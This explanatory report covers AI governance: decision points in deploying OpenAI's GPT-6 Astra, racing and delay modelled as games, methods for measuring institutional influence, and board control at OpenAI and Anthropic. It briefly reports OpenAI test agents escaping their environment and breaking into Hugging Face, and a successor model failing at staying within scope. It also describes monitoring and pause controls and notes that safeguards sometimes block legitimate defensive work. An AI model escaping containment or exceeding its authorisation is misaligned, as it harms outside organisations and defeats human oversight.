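# Which institutions shape how advanced AI is built and deployed, and which could coordinate it

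## What has to be coordinated when advanced AI is built and deployed?

Advanced AI usually means general-purpose models, each of which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable ones. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or with customers and the public (external deployment). Many institutions influence these steps. An institution is any lasting body or set of rules that shapes decisions, such as a company board or a court. AI governance, as Allan Dafoe described it in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concerns how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. Coordination is narrower and happens when two or more developers or states make their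 decisions depend on one another's, for example by delaying a release together.

There is no official register of frontier developers. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, written when governments had barely begun to regulate AI, counted half a dozen companies able to train cutting-edge models and said the most important decisions about training and deployment were almost entirely up to them. The field has widened a little since then, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. Five are American or American-owned (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), and one is French (Mistral).

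How close the leading developers are depends on the measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in one top tier, based on scores from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points and DeepSeek had 1,424, which under the standard rating formula means Anthropic would win about 61% of the votes in a direct match. By this measure, the American lead over China has almost disappeared. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Votes on everyday questions probably hide differences that show up on hard tasks, so Epoch's figure looks like the better guide to dangerous capabilities,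 though seven months is still a short lead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (for xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. The list includes neither Mistral nor any Chinese company.

### One model's decision points

A decision point is a moment when someone can choose whether to fund, train, internally use, release, restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, passed most of these points fairly publicly.

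Building advanced AI first requires coordinating funding and hardware. OpenAI's largest training run so far, for Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most of AI's arithmetic) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Investors and suppliers have to commit to a project of that size before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

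The next point is training, which can last for months. Its later stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

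The next stage is internal use, which outsiders easily overlook because nothing has been announced yet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend and can block it before staff start using it. From 7 August the company also monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

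On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the company's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

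Public release followed on 3 September and involved several separate choices. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got Astra first, and that a day later it began to reach Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans. OpenAI also had to choose how much the public version would refuse. In its own tests with prompts designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers publish theirs, which lets anyone copy and run the model.

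Either the developer or a customer can restrict a model. OpenAI's monitors can halt a task in progress, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. Semafor reported in the week of Astra's launch that the Pentagon had affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model. The last point is withdrawal, and OpenAI has not withdrawn Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

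### Which decisions a developer can take back

Before releasing a model, a developer can reverse much of what it has done, except the spending. A company that stops a training run still has its chips, its data and its last saved copy of the model. OpenAI stopped and restarted training twice in 2026; the second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. However, a company that pauses loses time, and AI developers compete on speed.

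An agreement that covered only public releases would miss part of the problem, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. Switching the model off does not undo what it has already done to other organisations' systems. The Hugging Face breach came out of internal testing, and OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

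After a hosted release, where the model runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can still tighten the safeguards, close accounts or shut the model down. These steps don't undo every effect of the release. For example, users still know about any security flaws they found with the model's help, and competitors have learned what is possible.

Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If that lag holds, a developer that restricts a newly released capability has a few months before something comparable is permanently available to everyone. A longer delay would require open-weight developers to restrict the capability too.

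### The deployment problem

Even if every developer handled all of these points conscientiously, the outcome could still be bad. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022) gave this difficulty its usual name, the AI deployment problem. (Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic.) A developer close to building a very powerful system may cause a catastrophe if it deploys too fast. If it waits, a less careful developer may deploy first. The sensible rule is to deploy when the risk of waiting exceeds the risk of deploying, but a developer can only guess at both risks, and Karnofsky points out that developers can easily conclude their own system is the safer one.

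A hypothetical example shows the effect of that bias. Two developers each have a model nearly ready, and whoever deploys first takes the whole market, so only the first model deployed affects the risk. Each believes that its own model carries a 2% risk of disaster and its rival's 5%. If the rival is sure to go ahead, deploying first cuts the risk from 5% to 2%, so a responsible company deploys. The other company reasons the same way. They cannot both be right about whose model is safer, and although neither was reckless by its own estimates, both passed up the option of waiting until the risk was lower for everyone.

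Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI this powerful could arrive soon, that it might pursue aims its makers never intended, and that tests may fail to reveal this. Not everyone accepts these premises, and those who doubt them will find the problem smaller. Ordinary misuse, for example of hacking skills like Astra's, still poses a milder version of it.

Developers do consider what happens if they pause alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled the promise back in February 2026. Its justification, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), concerned the consequences of one developer pausing by itself. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies across the industry had also weakened key commitments while their models grew stronger, according to Axios'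 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But OpenAI did delay Astra in August without waiting for other developers to join it, though that delay lasted weeks, which is easier for a company to accept than a year.

### Two games between two developers

What would help two developers in this position depends on what they want, and game theory gives a fairly exact answer. In this example, each developer chooses between delaying release for safety work and racing to release. The payoffs are again invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit and avoiding disaster.

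The game in the table below is a prisoner's dilemma. The entries are one developer's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The other delays | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each side gets 1 more by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had delayed. A promise to delay does not help, since each side gains by breaking it.

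Suppose an institution imposes a penalty *f*, with probability *q*, on a developer that races. Racing then brings 4 − *qf* if the other developer delays and 1 − *qf* if the other races, while delaying still brings 3 or 0, respectively. Delaying is better in both cases when *qf* is above 1. An inspectorate that catches half of all offenders therefore needs a penalty above 2, while one that catches a tenth needs a penalty above 10, which is two and a half times the largest payoff in the game and perhaps more than a company could pay. If the institution also has a probability *e* of wrongly punishing a developer that delays, the condition becomes (*q* − *e*)*f* > 1, which requires a larger penalty.

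Developers who expect to meet again can sometimes keep to a delay without an outside penalty. Suppose each delays until the other races, and then races in every later round. A developer that breaks the delay gets 4 in that round and 1 in each later round, while one that keeps delaying gets 3 every round. Delaying is the better choice if the chance of each further round is at least one third. This only works if each developer can see what the other did. It also fails if developers believe that the winner takes everything, because they then expect no further round. Dafoe warned that this belief gives them a strong incentive to "cut corners".

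A slight change in the payoffs can turn the problem into an assurance game (also called a stag hunt), in which each developer prefers to delay if the other does.

| Assurance game | The other delays | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Neither developer gains here by racing while the other delays, but each may race for fear of being the only one to delay. If a developer thinks the other will delay with probability *p*, delaying is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Delaying is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. The developers' choices can change with their confidence in each other, even if their preferences stay the same. At 60% confidence both race (2.6 against 2.4), and at 70% both delay (2.8 against 2.7).

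So solving the assurance game takes credible information, and solving the prisoner's dilemma takes enforcement. Proof that a rival is waiting can persuade a developer to wait in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gain from racing is 1 whatever the value of *p*. Different institutions therefore matter for different problems. An outside auditor, of the kind the Accord's signatories agreed to hire by the end of 2026, may make a breach more likely to be detected, but if no penalty follows, *f* is zero and so is the expected penalty, *qf*. The same auditor could be enough in an assurance game if rivals saw and trusted the findings. A regulator or court that can impose large penalties works in both games. Even a weak penalty helps when the main problem is that developers lack confidence that their rivals will wait. In the assurance game it lowers the required *p* to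 (2 − *qf*)/3, so an expected penalty of 0.5 reduces it from two thirds to one half.

Developers' public statements are weak evidence of which game they are playing. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed him. But in both tables, developers do better if they all delay than if they all race, so a developer would endorse joint delay in either game. Stronger evidence would be what a company does once it is confident that its rivals are waiting, but that situation has hardly arisen.

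It is also possible that neither table fits. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Karnofsky "strongly rejects" the idea of a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers would rather race even when everyone else stops, there is no shared preference for slowing down that an agreement could protect. Information would not change those developers' minds, and any penalty would have to outweigh their desire to race as well as their fear of falling behind.

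Some people oppose coordinated delay altogether. President Trump opposes it on the grounds that the United States cannot let China take the lead, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarised his position in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Epoch puts the average American lead at seven months, so an American pause of that length could erase it if Chinese developers kept going. Others distrust the companies. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) argues that the call to slow down let the largest developers pose as the natural choice to write safety rules, with compliance costs that they can absorb more easily than smaller competitors. Delay also withholds benefits, some of them protective. OpenAI concedes that Astra's extra safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems against attack.

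## How can the influence of an institution be measured?

An institution influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. The best-known version of this idea comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, whose *The Concept of Power* (1957) defines one person's power over another as the ability to get him to do something he would not otherwise do. Influence is hard to measure this way because nobody can rerun the release of a model without the board, the regulator or the chip supplier. Researchers instead use indirect evidence, such as formal rules, business ties, insiders' opinions and records of past decisions, and they often identify different institutions as influential depending on which evidence they use.

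### Lists of who is involved

Measuring the influence of institutions requires a list of candidates, and several exist for AI. *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas, contains one of the most thorough. Maas distinguishes key actors, whose decisions significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, from levers, the tools they can use. Pathways are the ways other people can influence how key actors use their levers. For example, a court is an actor, its rulings are levers, and a training course for judges is a pathway. The list of actors includes developers, chip makers, governments, standards bodies and Hollywood.

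Such a list helps researchers avoid omissions, but Maas does not rank the actors, and he writes that their importance "differs hugely between worldviews". He also estimates that the review covers at best about 70% of the relevant work. Parts of it quickly became outdated. He listed nine companies as leading firms pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work), and only four of them are among the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026.

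*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* is an open project covering people and organisations that could shape American AI policy. It has 12 categories, from frontier developers to journalists and philanthropic foundations. Anyone who works in these areas can suggest an entry, so the map will probably over-represent people who hear about it and take the time to contribute. Its organisers still call it a test version. They want to show where each actor stands and which partnerships might form, and they hope to build a political alliance among the people they map. They do not try to measure how much any of them can change policy.

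Other maps trace how a rule reaches an engineer. AI policy practitioners drew one from their experience in Europe, the United States and international bodies, showing 17 activities and three routes between them. On the longest route, researchers produce recommendations, lobbyists take these to lawmakers, and agencies and standards bodies turn the resulting law into detailed requirements. A company's compliance staff then translate the requirements into tests that its developers must run. On the shorter routes, an industry coalition or a group inside one company sets the rules instead. The map leaves out military and trade policy, which the practitioners felt they knew too little about or found too specialised.

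The map also leaves out the press, as a reader pointed out. One of the map's makers replied that they had not seen the press have much influence on AI governance. In their view, scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data moved policymakers only because lobbyists and advisers kept bringing them up. This is a weak reason to leave out the press, because if the lobbyists needed the scandal to make their case, the reporting was as necessary to the result as the lobbying.

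### Formal position and veto holders

The simplest way to measure an institution's influence is to read the rules. Charters, statutes, licences and contracts set out who must approve a decision, who can forbid it and who appoints those people. The results are easy to check, but they overstate powers that nobody uses and miss influence that no document records. For example, a regulator may go twenty years without using its power to block a product, while a founder who no longer holds any office may still get the decisions he wants.

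*Veto Players* (George Tsebelis, 2002) bases its theory on formal position. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is required for a decision to go ahead. If everyone's preferences stay the same, adding a veto player never makes change easier, and makes it harder only if the new player rejects something that all the others would have accepted. Suppose a company will release a model immediately unless its chief executive, board and main investor all agree to a delay. The chief executive would accept up to six weeks, the board up to four and the investor up to two, so the delay cannot exceed two weeks. Adding a fourth veto player who would accept up to three weeks changes nothing, so counting veto players can mislead if the count ignores what they want.

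The power of a veto also depends on what happens without an agreement. If a model stays unreleased until everyone agrees, any veto holder can delay it alone. When developers try to coordinate a delay, they usually all carry on unless they reach an agreement, so any developer whose participation the others insist on can prevent the delay. If six developers each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all six would agree is about 53%. With nine developers, it is 39%. In practice, their decisions would depend on one another, and including a feared rival might make the others more willing to agree, as in the assurance game.

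### How replaceable a supplier is

A party can influence a decision without being able to veto it. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure such a party's share of the power, which they applied to the United States Congress, among other bodies. Their method considers every order in which the parties to a decision could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the pivotal party is the one whose arrival gives the coalition everything it needs to go ahead. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the proportion of orders in which it is pivotal.

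Suppose releasing a model requires its developer, D, and computing power from either of two suppliers, A or B. The three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Pivotal party |
|---|---|
| D, A, B | A |
| D, B, A | B |
| A, D, B | D |
| A, B, D | D |
| B, D, A | D |
| B, A, D | D |

D is pivotal in four of the six orders and has 2/3 of the power, while A and B have 1/6 each. If A is the only supplier, there are two orders, and D and A are each pivotal in one, so each has 1/2 of the power. A's power therefore triples when B disappears, even if A's product and contract stay the same. With *n* interchangeable suppliers, each has 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) of the power, so five suppliers would have 1/30 each.

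Having two suppliers does not always protect a developer. If A and B are each too small to serve developer D alone, D needs both, and each of the three parties has 1/3. If B could step in only after a year, A is effectively the sole supplier for a release planned next month.

The exact fractions depend partly on convention. The Banzhaf index, a common alternative, counts how often a coalition that could go ahead would fail if a given party left. In the first example, it gives D 3/5 and the suppliers 1/5 each. Both indices describe how the rules divide power, regardless of what the parties want. A supplier with an index of 1/2 may not want to use that power if its income depends on selling computing power.

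### Networks and dependencies

Network analysts look beyond a single decision to the ties between organisations. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) recounts Rowley's 1997 argument that a stakeholder's influence depends on its position in a network, for example as a broker between groups that have no other contact.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) applied network analysis to AI. They started from 36 model developers, ran Google searches for every month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents. They removed rarely mentioned actors and several kinds of relationship, then ranked the remaining 4,520 actors, connected by 37,472 links, in several ways.

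| Measure | What gives an actor a high score | Top actor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Having many links | Google | 1,345 |
| Betweenness | Lying on the shortest routes between other actors | Google | 0.163 |
| PageRank | Having links from actors that are themselves well linked | OpenAI | 0.051 |
| Two-hop reach | Having many actors within two steps downstream | Nvidia | 1,817 |
| SpringRank | Standing near the start of chains of supply | TSMC | 1.60 |

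The most influential organisation in AI is Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, depending on the measure. Governments score low because these measures leave out regulation and disputes. US federal agencies have the third-lowest score (−0.70) on SpringRank, which here covers only the supply of goods and services, because they mostly buy from others. This score may accurately reflect who supplies whom, but it is a poor guide to who can stop an AI release, since a government can also regulate the companies it buys from.

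Cen and colleagues count relationships, not money, so their data also give little information about size. The best-connected tenth of companies have 80% of the relationships between companies. Relationships in chips and computing are the most concentrated. Although 740 companies appear in that part of the network, the concentration is about the same as if 18 firms shared all the relationships equally. The data omit private contracts, and the researchers searched in English, from San Francisco, and focused on model developers. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 fully matched their sources, one had an error and four could no longer be checked. Sources can also disagree. Reports from February 2026 put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion or at roughly $20 billion.

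Dependency analysis examines what would happen if a single link broke, such as a developer's supply of computing power. The researcher needs to know how long the developer's reserves would last, how soon a substitute could arrive and what it would cost. A developer with three months of spare computing power that needs nine months to change supplier would be short for six months. Organisational theorists call this resource dependence, and Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used it to study AI supply chains in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. They observe that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another, so a model provider may have power over its customers even when competing models exist.

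A well-connected supplier isn't necessarily hard to replace. Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by counting each actor's ties to clusters of organisations other than its own. TSMC tops the SpringRank list but comes eighth on this measure in chips and computing, behind OpenAI. It has relatively few customers, but their number doesn't show how quickly they could find another manufacturer.

Market share can also mislead. *Advanced AI Governance* gives Intel 62% of the GPU market and Nvidia 20%, almost certainly because those figures include the graphics processors built into ordinary PCs. Someone planning a training run needs a much narrower definition of the market. The section on chip makers, cloud companies and electricity covers how much power the suppliers of AI training chips have.

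### Asking insiders

Contracts and supply links don't show informal influence, such as whose phone calls a chief executive returns, but insiders may know about it. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter used insiders' knowledge to find out who ran Atlanta. He collected lists of prominent residents, had a panel of well-informed locals pick the most influential, and interviewed the roughly forty leaders who remained. This reputational method can uncover informal influence, but informants may repeat one another's impressions or confuse fame with power, and asking them who runs a city assumes that somebody does.

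Decision makers can report on their own influence too. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent personalised questionnaires to 12 people in academia, government, business and civil society in North America and Europe. The questions covered 13 levers of power, including regulators, professional norms, conferences and the labels people use for AI. Most respondents felt they could change their organisations, but a senator said he had little influence over the people he worked with.

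Some answers suggest that self-reports need checking. Nearly everyone who answered the question said that stakeholders could contact them, but Mackenzie and colleagues think the general public cannot reach most of the respondents. One public servant claimed to be accessible but declined most of the questions and insisted on anonymity. The study ends with five untested hypotheses, including that informal methods are gaining ground on formal ones. It prints portraits of ten respondents and identifies none of them as working for a frontier developer. The study is better evidence of how powerful people see themselves than of who affects a model's release.

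How much attention an institution gets also depends on the claim it makes. In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood defined salience as the degree of priority managers give to competing stakeholder claims, and proposed that it depends on power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to bring about an intended result. A claim is legitimate if people accept it as proper under shared norms, and urgent if it is both important and time-sensitive. A criminal who has stolen a model's weights and demands a ransom has power and urgency but no legitimacy. A hospital that a new model could help someone attack has a legitimate and urgent claim, but may lack the power to make the developer listen.

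Hopkins and colleagues adapted this scheme to AI by focusing on power and urgency, because they consider AI supply chains too new to have settled standards of legitimacy. They also left regulators out of their main categories because they saw them as only beginning to shape these supply chains. This omission is reasonable in a study of who suffers harm and who can remedy it, but not in a study of releases. Salience helps to predict whose concerns a developer will hear, but the developer may still release the model despite those concerns.

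### Tracing decisions

Dahl thought that Hunter had measured reputations for power rather than power. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he examined actual decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He recorded who had started successful proposals and who had blocked other proposals. Few people apart from the mayor had much influence in more than one of these areas.

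Decision tracing applies the same approach to a single decision, using documents and timing to see who changed its outcome. Suppose a developer postpones a release on 5 March and an evaluator publishes a critical report on 7 March. The report could have caused the delay only if the developer knew its contents before 5 March, which a dated draft or email could show. Researchers can also check whether the developer delayed similar models that no evaluator had criticised. The method's main weakness when applied to AI is that developers hold most of the documents and choose which to publish. A company may prefer to credit its own caution for a delay that a customer or an official forced on it.

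Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power also keeps matters off the agenda, so someone who studies only decisions will miss the proposals that nobody dared to make. Matthew Crenson later studied this kind of inaction by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson concluded that its reputation for power had kept the issue off the agenda for years without the company having to campaign against controls. Steven Lukes went further in *Power* (1974), arguing that the powerful can prevent grievances from forming by shaping what people want.

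Tracing only the releases that made headlines would miss decisions that never came before any outside body, such as whether to train a model at all. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) draws on Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act. It locates this power in finance, supply chains, technical standards and cloud platforms as well as in the ownership of models. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that actors use different forms of power in response to one another, so even an accurate account of who holds power can soon be out of date.

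The agenda objection is right, but it can make claims about power impossible to refute if debate is taken as a sign of an institution's weakness and silence as a sign of its strength. Crenson's comparison avoids this problem because East Chicago shows what might have happened in Gary. A claim that an AI company has kept an issue off the agenda needs similar evidence, either a comparable place where the issue came up or documents that show someone suppressing it.

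### Putting a number on influence

Evidence from all these methods can go into one rough estimate. Define an institution's influence on a decision as

P(the institution acts in time) × [P(outcome if it acts) − P(outcome if it does not)].

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month, and two hypothetical institutions, a court and an evaluator, could each cause a delay of at least four weeks. The court has a 20% chance of issuing an order in time, and an order would raise the chance of such a delay from 10% to 90%, so the court's influence is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The evaluator has an 80% chance of reporting in time, but its report would raise the chance of a delay only from 10% to 25%, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.

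The court has slightly more influence than the evaluator, even though it usually does nothing. It raises the chance of a delay by 16 percentage points, from 10% to 26%. The ranking could easily reverse if the developer brought the release forward, because the evaluator would have more influence once the court's chance of acting in time fell below 15%. The inputs are also guesses. If the court's chance of acting in time could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, its influence lies between 0.08 and 0.24. That range includes the evaluator's 0.12, so the two would be too close to rank.

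The formula can underestimate the influence of an institution that people fear. A developer may postpone a risky release because it expects the court to block it. The court then never acts, so the formula attributes no influence to it. In such cases, it is better to compare what happens when the court has its powers with what would happen without them.

Institutions can also duplicate each other's effects. If a regulator and an insurer would each have stopped a release, removing either one changes nothing, so the formula gives both an influence of zero. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each of them 1/2, which makes more sense for dividing credit. But zero is more useful for deciding whether to set up the insurer when the regulator already works well.

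### A procedure for a real decision

The methods work best in combination, since each can correct some of the others' errors. The following steps suit most decisions about a model.

1. Fix the decision, with a developer, an outcome and a date. "Influence on AI" is too vague to measure, but an observer can check whether a particular company publishes the weights of a particular model before 1 June.

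2. List everyone whose consent or inputs the decision needs, and estimate how long it would take to replace each of them. Interviews can add people who appear in no charter or contract, including those who could keep the question from coming up.

3. Trace past cases of the same kind, preferably from documents written at the time. Include cases in which the institution stayed silent, because a collection of its successes will make any institution look powerful. The pauses and withdrawn releases of 2026 provide several cases for a later section.

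4. Estimate the counterfactual. Suppose an evaluator objected to 8 of 20 planned releases, and developers delayed 4 of those 8 and 3 of the other 12. The delay rates are 50% and 25%, which gives the evaluator an influence of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The true figure is probably lower, because evaluators tend to object to risky models, some of which the developers would have delayed anyway.

5. Look for disconfirming cases, and decide beforehand what would count as one. In the example, they include the 4 models that developers released on time despite an objection. If the 3 delays without an objection all involved models as risky as the ones the evaluator criticised, the evaluator may have had no influence at all.

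## Who inside an AI company can stop or delay a model?

A chief executive can usually delay a model. It is less clear who could delay one that the chief executive wants to release. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can replace the board. This chain of authority differs at each of the five large American developers.

| Company | Who elects the board | Does the chief executive share in that control? |
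|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Yes, he sits on the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (four seats) and the co-founders (three seats) | Yes, he is one of seven co-founders |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding about half of the votes | No |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Yes, he is Zuckerberg |
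| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding most of the votes | Yes, he is Musk |

At Meta and SpaceX, a director who blocked a release against the chief executive's wishes could lose the seat at the next election, so the board can hardly veto a release independently. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but Musk kept control. Google's chief executive does not control the votes, and its two founders could in principle back the board against him. The 2025 versions of Google's and Meta's safety frameworks left decisions about dangerous models to internal bodies or senior managers. Neither company has an overseer like the Foundation or the Trust.

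### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025, the non-profit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been called OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% when the restructuring closed, with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors. A 26% stake would not normally give the Foundation control, but it also holds a special class of shares that does. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out most of this chain of control.

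1. The Foundation's board appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them.

2. Those directors hire the chief executive and can dismiss him.

3. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote on directors.

4. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order extra safeguards. It can also halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

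The committee's power to halt a release is the most important one for stopping a single model, because the committee can use it without dismissing anyone. The memorandum also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. A director therefore cannot defend releasing a risky model by pointing to the revenue it would bring in. But a director can still argue that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead, since the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

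Outside shareholders cannot vote the Foundation out, and it keeps control unless its own board gives up the special shares. But others may be able to remove the directors it appoints. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Delaware's attorney general had announced that the Foundation had the sole power both to appoint and to remove directors. The California memorandum uses "sole" only for appointments, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain describes the right to fire directors as non-exclusive. If the campaigners are right, others could remove a director who blocks a release, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

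A bigger weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. Christiano also advises CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, but takes no part in its matters concerning OpenAI. The other nine directors are in effect overseeing themselves. They can also change the safety committee's authority, provided they tell California's attorney general in advance. Transformer reported a complaint that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

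### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between trustees and founders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company. The Trust at first elected one of five directors and was due to elect three later, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the Trust. By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Trust elected four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

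Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the founders' half of the arrangement. The seven co-founders are the members of a separate company, Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Founder LLC can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined. Each founder has one vote within it, so any four of them can decide how it uses its share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

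The trustees have no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and no explicit veto over models. To stop a model he wants to release, they would have to persuade the four directors they elected, or replace them with people willing to act. Those four would then be a majority of the board and could overrule or dismiss him. This could work if the release were months away, but would probably take too long if it were a week away. It also isn't clear that the decision to release a model must go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement that it must.

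The Trust can also be overridden. In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the later filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if they joined with the employees, whose shares carry votes on only a few matters. The power to override the trustees therefore seems to have moved from investors to insiders. Those insiders have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, a holding worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 per share.

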